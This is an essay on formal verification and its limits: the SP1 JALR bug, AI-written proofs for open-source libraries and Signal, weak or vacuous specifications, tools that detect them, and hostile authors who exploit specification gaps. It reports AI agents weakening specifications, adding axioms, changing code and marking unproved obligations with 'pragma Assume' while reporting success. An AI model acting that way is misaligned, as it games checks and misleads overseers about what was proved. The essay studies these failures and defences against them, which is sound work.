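Even a perfect description helps only if the theorem uses the relevant part. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026), the example is a proof against the Sail model that left room for a real bug. SP1 Hypercube runs RISC-V programs and produces cryptographic evidence that they ran correctly. For each instruction, it has a set of equations that a correct record of that step should satisfy. In October 2025 its developer, Succinct Labs, announced proofs for 62 instructions. One was JALR, which jumps to an address computed from a register $r$ and a constant $i$. The bug works as follows:

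1. The standard requires the processor to add $r$ and $i$ and then set the last bit of the sum to zero. If $r = 4{,}000$ and $i = 97$, the sum is 4,097 and the jump goes to 4,096.
2. SP1 omitted the second step, so it took 4,097 as the destination.
3. Its equations also require the destination to be a multiple of 4. Since 4,097 isn't, SP1 rejects a jump that the standard permits.
4. The theorem about JALR assumed that $r + i$ is a multiple of 4. In that case the last bit is already zero, so omitting the step makes no difference and the theorem is true.

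According to a comment in the proof, this assumption could be derived from the equations in a newer version. Deriving it would have made the theorem look stronger without exposing the bug, because the theorem shows that every step SP1 accepts is correct, and SP1 accepts no jumps of this kind. Exposing the bug would have required trying to prove the converse, that SP1 accepts every correct step, which Gunton notes nobody had proved.

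The official RISC-V tests found the bug. SP1 passed 62 of the 64 tests in the relevant set, failing the JALR test and a test for an instruction it had never implemented. The bug may matter little in practice because compilers almost never produce such jumps.

### Programs that never crash

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much broader project with the company Theorem, covering 239 entry points in 123 libraries instead of one program. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the project, called OSS-Verify, works without a specification written for each library.

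Many open-source libraries already have *fuzz harnesses*, small programs that pass random data to the library to look for crashes. The project compiles the library and its harness into one RISC-V program and adds *sanitizers*, checks that turn an invalid memory access into a crash. A tool then generates the theorem that for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion. The theorem must hold for every response the modelled Linux system can give and for every memory layout in the model. Unlike the xv6 theorem, it guarantees that the program finishes.

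Claude writes the proof and Rocq checks it. If Claude finds a bug, it patches the library, and the tool generates a new theorem about the patched program. An agent could remove every crash by deleting the useful code, so the project penalises patches, audits them, and gives credit for proving which inputs they affect.

According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs come to about 180 million lines. They led to the discovery of hundreds of bugs, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Some bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach.

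The library developers wrote most of the specification without knowing it, because they wrote the harnesses for testing. Some harnesses check more than crashes, for example that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, and in those cases the theorem covers that too. But a harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls. Lim and colleagues constructed an example of a library that reads data in pieces:

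```c
if (len > h->cap)
    len = h->cap;
memcpy(buf, h->data + h->pos, len);
h->pos += len;
```

Here `cap` is the total size of the data and `pos` is how much the program has already read. The code limits each read to the total size when it should limit it to what remains. Suppose there are 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 of them twice. The first read is fine. The second starts at position 40 and copies another 40 bytes, so it goes

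$$40 + 40 - 64 = 16$$

bytes past the end. The harness opens the data, reads once and closes it. At that first read `pos` is 0, so the limit is right and the no-crash theorem is true for every input. The library is still unsafe for anyone who reads twice.

Lim and colleagues are fuzzing researchers proposing an alternative, so they chose an example that suits their case. Their point holds without that example, because a theorem about one sequence of calls can't cover the others. They suggest a *verification harness*, which treats its input as a list of instructions to call the library's functions in any permitted order. One theorem about such a harness would cover every program that uses the library properly. They have published harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges. The proofs will be harder, because they must handle call sequences of any length.

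Somebody also has to define "properly". If a harness allowed programs to read from a closed file, the theorem would be false even if the library were correct. The original gap would return if the harness allowed only one read per file. Lim and colleagues use AI agents to extract the rules from the code and documentation, and they check the results by hand.

The project trusts the harnesses, the theorem statements, the models of RISC-V and single-threaded Linux, Rocq, and the computer Rocq runs on. It does not need to trust the compiler, because the proof is about the compiler's output. But most people run these libraries on Arm or x86 processors, without the sanitizers. Their copies are compiled separately, so they still have to trust the compiler. A proof about an x86 program would help. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, October 2026) presents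 what the companies involved believe is the first published proof covering a whole Linux process of this kind.

### Signal's protocol in machine code

The third project has the most ambitious specification. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code system proved security properties of a small command-line program that uses libsignal, Signal's official code library. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks and produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean. (The announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as over three million.)

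The theorems cover two people setting up a conversation and exchanging messages on a 64-bit Arm processor. One of the two kinds of theorem is *symbolic*, like Lowe's analysis of the Needham–Schroeder protocol. It treats cryptography as perfect, so an attacker without the key learns nothing from an encrypted message. Under this assumption, the team proved that the initial handshake stays secret even from an attacker with a quantum computer.

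The other theorems are *computational*. They allow for imperfect cryptography and relate the security of the whole protocol to that of its components. In simplified form, such a theorem bounds an attacker's chance of success by

$$\Pr[\text{attack succeeds}] \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_n,$$

where each $\varepsilon_i$ is the chance of breaking one component, such as the encryption or the signature scheme. Nobody has proved that these chances are small, so each is an assumption based on years of failed attacks. These theorems cover secrecy and authenticity, including the protection of old messages after someone steals a key, but only against attackers without quantum computers.

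The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of security specifications and processor description, roughly three times the length of seL4's C code. Lean can't check whether those lines are right, so people have to review them. The team made one useful check by putting two old bugs back into test versions of the program. Machine-checked proofs showed that each version violated a symbolic security theorem, so the specification is strong enough to exclude those two bugs. In the same kind of check in the IronFleet study, the altered program still passed. Two known bugs are a small sample, but the method takes little effort and other projects could copy it.

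According to EconoTimes, the work excludes key generation. That is a serious omission, because an attacker who can guess a key doesn't need to attack the protocol. Between 2006 and 2008, a faulty patch in Debian Linux caused OpenSSL to choose from only about 32,000 keys of each type and size. The encryption worked as designed, but an attacker could try every key. The proof also doesn't cover the rest of libsignal or the Signal app, including group conversations.

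### Three older objections

The philosophical dispute about such proofs is older than these systems. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other people have read the proof, discussed it and used the result in their own work, which is how most errors come to light. They argued that proofs about programs can't earn the same trust because they are so long and dull that nobody will read them. They imagined a programmer who gives a verifier a 300-line program and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED".

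De Millo and colleagues were right that nobody would want to read proofs of program correctness, but proof checkers have largely answered this objection. A small program that many people have examined can check 1.6 million lines of proof. Their second argument has held up better. What people want from a program starts out informal, so someone has to turn it into a formal statement, and no formal proof can cover that step.

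The social process they described still exists, but it now applies to models and specifications. For example, several projects use the Sail description of RISC-V for different purposes, engineers run official tests against it, and a team working on an unrelated kernel found one of its errors. A specification for a single library, used by one company, gets much less of this attention.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) objected to the word "correct". One example is from 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning system reported a Soviet missile attack after its radar in Greenland detected the rising moon. Comparing the program with its specification would not have revealed the fault, because the designers hadn't thought of the moon. Smith argued that every program depends on a model of the world and that every model leaves things out. A proof can show that a program agrees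 with a specification, but both are descriptions, whereas the computer acts on the world itself.

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, made the argument about the machine more precise. One can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical object, and about what a program does on an abstract machine. But a program running on a computer is a physical process, so only observation can support the claim that the real machine behaves like the abstract one. Fetzer thought De Millo and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion for the wrong reason, because the difficulty would remain even if people did read the proofs.

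The article caused an uproar, and ten computer scientists wrote to the journal to complain that it misrepresented the purpose of verification. Much of the dispute was about whether anyone had claimed more for verification than Fetzer thought it could do. The later web pages calling seL4 "unhackable" suggest that his warning was worth making, even if specialists didn't need it.

### What a lower model removes

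Let $\mathrm{Beh}_{\mathrm{real}}(P)$ be what the program does on a physical machine, and $W$, as before, the behaviours that its users would accept. Users are safe if

$$\mathrm{Beh}_{\mathrm{real}}(P) \subseteq \mathrm{Beh}_M(P) \subseteq S \subseteq W.$$

Only the middle relation connects two mathematically defined things, so only it can be proved. Fetzer's argument is about the first relation, and Smith's is about the first and the last. Both arguments are sound, and proving more doesn't refute them.

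But proving more can replace a weak assumption with a better one. A proof about C code has to assume that the compiler, the runtime and the handwritten assembly all match the model. A proof about the binary has to assume instead that the processor follows its instruction set, which almost every other program on that machine also relies on. Manufacturers test this heavily, and a fault that affects one program is likely to have affected others.

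Such a proof would probably have exposed several faults from the record. One is the overflow in the Lean runtime that lean-zip relied on. In a proof about the binary, $P$ includes the runtime's instructions and the model's arithmetic wraps too, so the attempt to prove that memory accesses stay in bounds would have failed at the overflow. A proof about the final bytes would probably also have exposed CompCert's printing errors, because it concerns the instructions that the compiler actually printed. The 11 bugs in xv6 and the hundreds in open-source libraries are more direct evidence because they were faults in real code.

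Extending proofs to lower levels also has drawbacks. Models of processors and devices are large, and any rule in them can be wrong, as the Sail error showed. A more detailed model may fit fewer machines. xv6's theorem is about a particular disk controller and write-ordering rule, so a different computer needs a different theorem. A lower-level model also doesn't make leaks easier to rule out unless it includes what an attacker can measure.

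Researchers have begun to extend proofs below the instruction set. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) covers a processor design that executes instructions out of order to save time. It proves that, for any number of cores, the behaviour visible to programs is always allowed by a simpler, in-order description. AI agents wrote most of the proof scripts and found an error in the specification of the out-of-order core that allowed behaviour the in-order description forbids. People reviewed about 500 lines of generated definitions by hand. A manufactured chip can still differ from its design, so an assumption remains, but it is now about manufacturing and physics instead of the logic of the circuit.

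None of this improves the last relation, $S \subseteq W$. Proving the faulty read function down to the level of transistors would not reveal that programs might call it twice. A better processor model would not have helped the early-warning system either, because the moon was part of the system's surroundings. To close such gaps, someone has to think of what the model is missing, such as the callers or the moon, and add it.

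## What do AI authors do today when a specification is loose?

The xv6 researchers left most of the intermediate specifications to AI agents but oversaw the final theorem. Many newer pipelines leave the whole specification to a language model. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well models turn informal descriptions into formal specifications, treats this step as the new bottleneck because agents have become good at writing code and proofs.

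When a specification is loose, AI agents have often done the minimum needed to pass the checker. They have left out postconditions, weakened statements that were hard to prove, and assumed what they couldn't prove, none of which requires bad intent.

### Accepted programs with nothing to prove

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how much an accepted proof establishes about AI-written code. They rebuilt a 2025 pipeline in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, the Dafny verifier checks it, and a compiler turns it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval, and Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs.

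A Dafny postcondition begins with the keyword `ensures`. The researchers counted how many accepted programs had a postcondition, and how many had one that mentioned a predicate or function from the specification file.

| Problem set | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs with a link to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
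| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

The prompt probably caused this. Its worked example, which the team copied from the original pipeline, contains a method without a postcondition and a main program full of `expect` statements about particular results. Dafny assumes these statements during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Claude wrote programs with the same structure, so for most of them Dafny proved properties such as termination but had no general statement about the answers to prove.

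The 1.9% reflects the pipeline's setup and is not evidence that Claude was avoiding a specification. Vempaty and colleagues blame the metric, because "99.1% verified" sounds like a claim that the answers are correct. Most were correct, with 92.6% of the programs passing HumanEval's basic tests. The 1.9% is also a little too low, because it excludes good postconditions that write the condition out in full instead of naming a predicate. The experiment used one model and one prompt, so it can't separate the prompt's effect from the model's usual behavior.

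The paper illustrates the problem with a function that should return the maximum of a list. The specification file defines a predicate called `MaxCorrect`. In one version the predicate is strong, but no postcondition mentions it, so Dafny never has to prove it. In the other version the link exists and the predicate is weak. In outline:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, m: int) { m >= 0 }

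method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, m)
{ m := 0; }
```

For the list [5, 3, 7], this method returns 0. Since $0 \ge 0$, the postcondition holds and Dafny accepts the method. A proper definition would require $m$ to be in the list and no element to exceed it:

$$m \in nums\ \wedge\ \forall x \in nums:\ x \le m.$$

The weak predicate is also too strict in places, since it rejects $-3$ as the maximum of [−5, −3].

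Vempaty and colleagues' own pipeline rejects any proof without the link. They ran it on two sets of Rust problems and kept the programs in which every component had passed both Dafny verification and the link check. Of 1,080 such programs in one set, 124 (11.5%) failed tests that the model had not seen, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) in the other. Weak specifications seem the likely cause, but errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could explain some of these failures.

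That left 1,316 programs in the second set that had passed every earlier check. The team then compared the programs' preconditions with reference ones and tested their postconditions on correct and incorrect outputs. Only 535 (40.7%) passed both checks. So even when the code was apparently correct, the specification often wasn't good enough to establish that.

### What the agents did to the xv6 specifications

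Early in the xv6 project, a single file held a function's specification, the definitions it used, and its proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that agents would change the specification to make the proof easier, or redefine terms in ways that made postconditions less useful or even vacuous. The researchers attribute this to confusion about the rules.

Another agent had to verify a function that allocates *inodes*, the records that describe files on disk. The agent didn't spot a bug in the code, and it got past the resulting obstacle by changing the kernel's code and adding an axiom.

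The repository's version of the theorem that the file system survives power failures was vacuous. It assumed that the disk held a fresh copy of the original file system after every restart, so a crash couldn't leave any damage for the next start to deal with.

A project document listed crash safety as still open, but only in one bullet point among many low-level details, and the researchers had not read the document in full. They found out near the end of the project, when they asked an agent to confirm that all the work was finished and to archive the documents, and it replied that crash safety was still open. It's not surprising that they missed the bullet point, since the project's design notes came to 165,505 lines in 238 files by October 2026.

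### 49,280 proofs and a wrong encoder

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a larger collection of agent-written software: cryptography, network protocols and a messaging client, mostly in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language for critical systems. Philipp used GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8. The prover, GNATprove, discharged 49,280 *obligations*, the individual statements it must prove. For most modules, these proofs show only that the code has no run-time errors, such as overflows or reads outside an array. A few parts, including the SHA-2 and AES families, also have proofs that they compute the right result.

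One of the other modules was FrodoKEM, a method of agreeing on a key that should resist quantum computers. It spreads a message over an 8-by-8 grid of numbers, and its three sizes store 2, 3 and 4 bits in each number. The agent's encoder always stored 2. For the smallest size this is right, and the code passed the official test values. For the largest size the message has 256 bits, and the grid could then hold only

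$$8 \times 8 \times 2 = 128.$$

GNATprove accepted the code for every size. The official test values for the larger sizes exposed the defect.

Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification, but the formal statement about the encoding seems to be missing rather than wrong. The paper's own table of results lists FrodoKEM only as proved free of run-time errors.

The agent's code for SSH, the remote-login protocol, had a similar fault. The standard computes each session key by hashing four values in a fixed order:

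$$\mathrm{HASH}(K \,\|\, H \,\|\, X \,\|\, \mathit{session\_id}).$$

The agent swapped $H$ and $X$, and every proof obligation was still proved. The opening handshake with OpenSSH also succeeded, because that part uses only $H$, but the first encrypted packet was wrong. Testing the agent's program against itself would not have revealed the error, because both copies would have made the same swap and could still have communicated.

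In those cases the agent proved everything it had to. In its first attempt at ML-KEM, it could not prove some obligations, so it marked them with `pragma Assume`, which makes GNATprove treat a statement as true, and reported success. A human reviewer caught this, and Philipp banned its use in the agent's instructions. The agent then excluded code from the proof in many places with the setting `SPARK_Mode => Off`. Some code, such as network access, legitimately needs that setting, so Philipp enforces the rule by review.

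Agents can also take an easier route without breaking any rule. *Vero* (2026), which tests agents on whole verified repositories, includes a mode in which the agent chooses its own implementation. In at least five cases, an agent replaced the reference algorithm with one that was easier to reason about. Agents proved all 250 specifications in those cases, but only 201 when they had to use the reference code. The researchers selected these cases because the agent had succeeded in one mode and not the other, so the difference isn't typical. An easier algorithm isn't necessarily a bad one, but if the specification doesn't cover speed, an agent can complete the proof with a slow algorithm, like the sort that took 77 years.

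### Trying the specification on right and wrong outputs

All of these failures got past a working proof checker. Researchers can examine the specification itself in several ways, and one of the easiest is to run it on test cases. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes two scores, one for accepting the correct output for each test input and one for rejecting that output after someone has altered it. On the input [5, 3, 7], `MaxCorrect` does what the first score requires by accepting 7, but it fails on the second because it also accepts 0. People can run these tests before any code exists.

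Lahiri gives the example of a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two arrays. It required the result to have no duplicates, and it required

$$\forall x:\ x \in \mathit{result} \Rightarrow (x \in a \wedge x \in b).$$

Expert human reviewers had labelled this specification strong, but an empty result satisfies it whatever the arrays contain. Replacing $\Rightarrow$ with $\Leftrightarrow$ fixes it. Across all the specifications, this kind of testing found three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that the reviewers had missed.

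These two scores concern only the postcondition. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, show what can go wrong with the precondition. They wrote several specifications, some deliberately bad, for the task of returning any integer $y$ greater than $x$.

| Precondition | Postcondition | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
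| True | $y > x$ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True | $y \ge x$ | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| True | $y = x + 1$ | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| $x > 0$ | $y > x$ | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| False | $y > x$ | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The precondition in the last row makes the specification vacuous, but the postcondition still gets perfect scores. The remedy is a third score, for the inputs the function has to handle. Nair and colleagues did not measure how often models write preconditions like this.

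It can be hard to test a specification by running it. A clause about all integers, for instance, cannot be tested directly. Nair and colleagues examined 469 specifications that had not passed this kind of test and found that errors in the testing software caused 357 of the results. They lacked the evidence to say whether the specification was at fault in the other 112.

Someone also has to supply the right outputs. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, as Philipp's did, one misreading of the standard can satisfy both. Comparing the specification with a trusted reference has the same weakness, since references contain mistakes too. Nair and colleagues found one for the area of a triangle with base $a$ and height $h$. In Lean, "and" binds more tightly than "implies", so the reference reads

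$$a = 0 \Rightarrow \bigl(r = 0 \wedge (a \ne 0 \Rightarrow 2r/a = h)\bigr).$$

This holds for any result $r$ whenever the base isn't zero, so it allows an area of 999 for a triangle with base 2 and height 3.

Lahiri argues that only the user can finally settle whether a specification is right. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri describes, therefore looks for inputs on which several candidate programs give different outputs and checks those with the user. For "find the shared elements from two lists", the user answers whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A "no" means that the user doesn't want repeats. In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without the tool and 84% with it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the questions took little effort to answer.

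The same idea works for models of whole systems. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) have agents write a formal model of an existing distributed or concurrent program, along with the invariants it should satisfy. They warn that an agent told to make the model match recorded runs of the program may weaken the invariants or distort the model until it fits. So Specula applies two tests. The model must allow every recorded run, and a *model checker* searches the states that the model can reach for any that violate an invariant. The second test would catch a model that passes the first by allowing everything, and the first would catch a model that passes the second by allowing nothing.

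Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems and reproduced every one in the real code. Developers have confirmed 68 of the 89 that the team reported. Reproducing a bug rules out false alarms, but can't reveal an invariant that is missing or too weak. Specula makes agents cite evidence for each invariant, partly because agents tend to copy textbook ones. For example, the textbook rule that committed data is already on disk doesn't hold for the MongoDB database, which users can set to confirm some writes before they reach disk.

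### Proving something that ought to follow

One way to test a specification is to try to prove other statements that should follow from it. The xv6 theorem now covers a user who saves the word "again" in a file, restarts the machine, and searches the file for that word. The machine can only print "again" or one of a few errors. Nobody could have proved this under the old assumption that a restart begins with a fresh disk, because that disk wouldn't contain the user's file.

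The console theorem did the same for the system calls. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich started to prove what `echo hello world` prints, they found that many of their specifications were slightly too weak. Strengthening them took many rounds of about an hour each.

These consequences are specific to one system, and somebody has to think of them. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, automate a more general one, that the specification allows only one output for each input. With precondition $P$ and postcondition $Q$, the statement is

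$$P(x) \wedge Q(x, y_1) \wedge Q(x, y_2)\ \Rightarrow\ y_1 = y_2.$$

To have Dafny prove that a specification allows only one result for each input, the tool writes a program that calls the method twice on the same input and asserts that the results are equal. This works because Dafny reasons about a call using only the method's specification, not its code. A specification for sorting integers would pass if it required the output to be sorted and a rearrangement of the input, but not if it only required the output to be sorted. Of 587 specifications that do allow only one result, the tool proved this automatically for 515.

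The tool also tries to prove `false` in the same place. If Dafny succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other, and the tool rejects the specification. If Dafny fails, the assumptions may be consistent, or Dafny may have missed a contradiction.

A specification can allow exactly one answer and still be wrong. Silva and colleagues found one whose only allowed behaviour didn't match the task's description. A correct specification can also fail the test because it allows several answers, as when a route planner may return any of several equally short routes.

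### Breaking the program on purpose

Fonseca and colleagues disabled IronFleet's check for repeated requests and found that the program still passed verification. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) turned this approach into a general tool. It makes 40 kinds of small changes to a program, such as deleting a statement or replacing a plus with a minus, and runs Dafny on each altered version.

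They applied it to 794 Dafny programs, which produced 118,458 altered versions. They examined 284 of the versions that Dafny accepted and found five weak specifications, or about one for every 241 lines of code. Much of the labour is in that examination, because some changes don't affect what a program does and Dafny is right to accept them.

DafnyCert removes most of this labour by running the original and the altered program on the same inputs. If Dafny accepts both and their outputs differ, the specification allows more than one answer. One method in its data computes how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The postcondition requires only that the answer isn't negative, so when the tool replaced the whole method with `result := 0`, Dafny accepted it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the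 replacement returns 0.

Silva and colleagues tested 3,910 methods from two benchmarks. The tool settled 91.3% of them automatically, and the team settled the rest with additional work. They found that 3,323 specifications (85%) were weak, meaning that they allowed more than one output. Some specifications came from a language model that had been asked for a strong specification. In the single-method files from this group, 252 of 359 specifications (70.2%) were weak. Human labellers did much better, but 19 of the 185 specifications they had called strong were also weak.

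The crudest change exposed the most. In one sample, replacing a method's entire body with default values such as 0 by itself exposed 69% of the weak specifications. Anyone who receives a verified program can try this in minutes.

The method can miss weak specifications because it tries only a limited set of changes. For 21 weak specifications, Dafny rejected every altered program that the tool produced. The method also compares only outputs, so it can't detect that a specification permits a slow program or one that leaks a secret. The DafnyCert results come from short, self-contained exercises, and Silva and colleagues expect industrial code to be harder.

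### Listing what nobody has proved

Proof assistants can list the axioms a theorem rests on. The xv6 build does this for its final theorem with Rocq's `Print Assumptions` command, which takes 17 of the build's 81 minutes. The list has three entries, of which one is a standard principle about when two functions are equal and two come from the processor model. If the final theorem had relied on the axiom that the agent added for inodes, the list would have included it.

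DafnyCert's validator is stricter and rejects any proof of a strong specification that contains an `assume` or a statement marked as an axiom. This rule is workable because short exercises don't need either one. But Philipp's network code needs its exemptions, so a person has to look at each one.

The command misses a lot because it lists axioms but not the conditions inside the theorem. The assumption of a fresh disk after every restart was such a condition, so the list would have looked just as good with or without it. The list would also have shown no problem with the 1,091 statements that had turned into `True` in the Lean port of CompCert, since proving `True` requires no axioms.

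### Keeping the specification out of the author's hands

After their early trouble, Kaashoek and Zeldovich gave each kernel function separate files for its specification, its machine code, its proof, and the links to the functions it calls. They told agents which files to change and which to leave alone. They call this highly effective but give no figures, and agents could have broken the convention. DafnyCert enforces the same separation mechanically. An author may write only in marked regions, and the validator regenerates everything else from the original and compares it byte by byte with what the author submitted.

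Locking a specification preserves any mistakes it already has. Locking one file is also not enough, because a specification uses terms that other files define, and the xv6 agents had sometimes weakened a postcondition by redefining its terms. So people need to protect and read every definition that the theorem depends on.

Rocq can also list those. The xv6 console theorem uses 630 definitions totaling 4,627 lines, on top of 21,212 lines of processor model. The definitions are tiny compared with the proof, but not much shorter than the kernel's own code.

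Reading and writing specifications reveals faults that a proof of safety would allow. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich specified `kill`, the system call that stops a process, they noticed that `kill(0)` marked an unused process slot as killed. The next process to take that slot would have been killed as soon as it started. No kernel invariant ruled this out, but it made the specification very odd, so they fixed the code.

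## What changes when the author is hostile and more capable than its reviewers?

The agents that weakened specifications in the xv6 project were looking for an easy way to finish an assigned task. A *hostile author* meets the specification while aiming at something the users don't want. People worried about such authors long before AI could write code. Ken Thompson warned in 1984, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and the slides *Weird Machines and revisiting “Trusting Trust” for binary toolchains* (Bangert, Shapiro and Bratus, 2013) repeat his warning.

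A proof seems to answer Thompson, because a proof checker gives the same verdict whoever wrote the program. The argument that this answer is incomplete goes as follows:

1. A specification admits a set of programs, namely all those that satisfy it in the model.
2. Users would accept only some of these programs.
3. The author chooses which program to submit.
4. An author who understands the layers outside the model better than the specification's writers can find an admitted program that users would reject, and can prove that it meets the specification.

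If all this is true, reviewers who check only the theorem will accept the program. In the notation used so far, the author is looking for a member of

$$D = \{P : \mathrm{Beh}_M(P) \subseteq S\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{Beh}_{\mathrm{real}}(P) \not\subseteq W\}.$$

For real software, $D$ is almost never empty. It includes the sorting program that takes 77 years and the one that sends a copy of the list to a stranger. But the slow program is only a nuisance. A hostile author needs a program that is useful to them, such as one that reveals a secret or misbehaves on an input they can supply later.

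### Two programs with the same proof

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula proposed that whoever supplies an untrusted program should also supply a proof that it obeys the host computer's safety policy. The host checks the proof and, without knowing who wrote the program, can determine "with certainty" that it is safe to run, where "safe" means only that it obeys the policy.

Vanegue (2014), in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, argued that many people expected more than this. They thought such a proof showed that a program did what its specification described and nothing else. In fact, Necula's system checks invariants at particular points in the program. A program that does extra work between those points still passes if the values at the points are right. Let $SP(\Pi, Inv, Post)$ mean that program $\Pi$ satisfies a safety proof with these invariants and postconditions. In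 general there is also a different program $\Pi'$ with

$$SP(\Pi', Inv, Post).$$

Vanegue calls this *program proof aliasing*. The extra work is a *weird machine*, security researchers' term for computation that a system can perform although nobody designed it to. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) lists examples from exception-handling data, the ELF format for executable files, and the interrupt handlers of embedded systems.

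According to Vanegue, unintended computation can get past a proof in four ways:

- The policy may be too loose, for example if it lets a program run its own data as code.
- The memory model may leave something out. CompCert's model at the time had no bit-fields of variable length, so it could not represent some conversions between 31-bit and 32-bit numbers.
- The description of the processor may omit details that a program can use.
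- The logic doesn't count how often a proof uses each hypothesis, so a program may be able to repeat operations without invalidating its proof.

The last of these is the least convincing as a separate category. Using a hypothesis twice can't make a false statement provable. If the host needs to limit how many times a program does something, the policy should include that limit, and leaving it out is an ordinary specification gap.

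Vanegue also describes an ideal system in which exactly one program satisfies each proof. It would have no aliasing, but every harmless optimization would need a new proof. He suggests looking for a less strict system, perhaps based on *linear logic*, which tracks how often a proof uses each assumption. That could help with resources in the model, but not with a cache that the model leaves out. He also recommends combining proofs with cryptographic signatures. A signature can show that nobody has altered a program since its author signed it, which doesn't help if the author is the attacker.

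Appel's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* describes another design, which reduces what the host must trust to the smallest possible set of axioms and the simplest possible verifier. Vanegue considers this design more resilient because its rules also state which parts of the machine each instruction leaves unchanged. He adds that attacks are still possible if the policy, the memory model or the description of the machine is incomplete.

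Vanegue gives no worked example of an attack and leaves a full definition of weird machines to future work. Aliasing isn't a defect in itself. A specification of sorting is useful partly because insertion sort and mergesort both meet it. The danger depends on how much harm the worst program allowed by the specification can do, and simple arithmetic can sometimes put a limit on that.

### How much a program can leak through its running time

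Suppose a function uses a 256-bit key chosen at random. Its specification determines every output but not the running time. An observer can time each call and distinguish $k$ different durations.

After $n$ calls, the observer has one of at most $k^n$ possible records. Each record leads to one guess at the key, so the observer can be right for at most $k^n$ of the $2^{256}$ keys. To be sure of finding the key, the observer needs

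$$k^n \ge 2^{256}, \quad\text{or}\quad n \ge \frac{256}{\log_2 k}.$$

In other words, each call carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits.

| Durations the observer can tell apart | Most bits per call | Fewest calls for the whole key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Impossible |
| 2 | 1 | 256 |
| 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 26 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 13 |

The bound holds no matter how capable the author is. It also holds if the observer chooses each call after seeing the results of earlier ones, because each call still has only $k$ distinguishable results. If every call takes the same time, the observer learns nothing from the running time.

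A loose time limit helps little. If the observer can measure microseconds and a call may take up to a second, $k$ is about a million and 13 calls may be enough. Reducing the limit a thousandfold, to a millisecond, only doubles the number of calls to 26.

The observer needs only 192 of the 256 bits if they can try $2^{64}$ keys, and getting those bits takes 192 calls at $k = 2$. Some secrets are also much smaller than a key, such as whether two companies plan to merge, which is a single bit.

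The same counting works for any choice that a specification leaves open. If 58 invoices have the same date, a sort that need not be stable can put them in

$$58! \approx 2.4 \times 10^{78}$$

orders, which is more than the number of 256-bit keys (about $1.2 \times 10^{77}$). One sorted list therefore has room for a whole key. If the specification requires stability, only one order is allowed, and it has room for nothing.

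### Why bug rates among honest engineers are a poor guide

Nobody has reported a functional correctness defect in seL4's verified code since 2009, and six processor-years of testing with random programs did not make CompCert produce wrong code. These records are good evidence that the theorems are true of the code, and a true theorem restricts a hostile author too. But because the records come from honest engineers and random tests, they can't show how easily someone could find a harmful program that the theorems allow.

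Suppose that, of all the programs an engineer might plausibly write for some task, one in a million has a harmful flaw that the proof doesn't exclude. An honest engineer submits one program, so the risk is one in a million. A hostile author can examine many candidates and submit the worst. If they draw ten million independently, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^7} \approx 0.99995.$$

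An author who understands the flaw can write the program directly, without searching for it. The risk from honest authors depends on how often they write a program in $D$ by accident, while the risk from a hostile author depends on whether they can find a useful program in $D$.

A hostile author can also exploit faults that ordinary use would rarely trigger. A random size would almost never have set off the overflow in Lean's runtime, but someone who knew about it would need only one attempt. If two independent faults each occur in one program in a thousand and do harm only together, honest engineers will produce the combination about once in a million programs, but a hostile author can include both deliberately.

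### Writing a program to fit a gap

An outside attacker has to find an input $x$ that makes someone else's program $P$ misbehave. A hostile author can choose $P$ and $x$ together.

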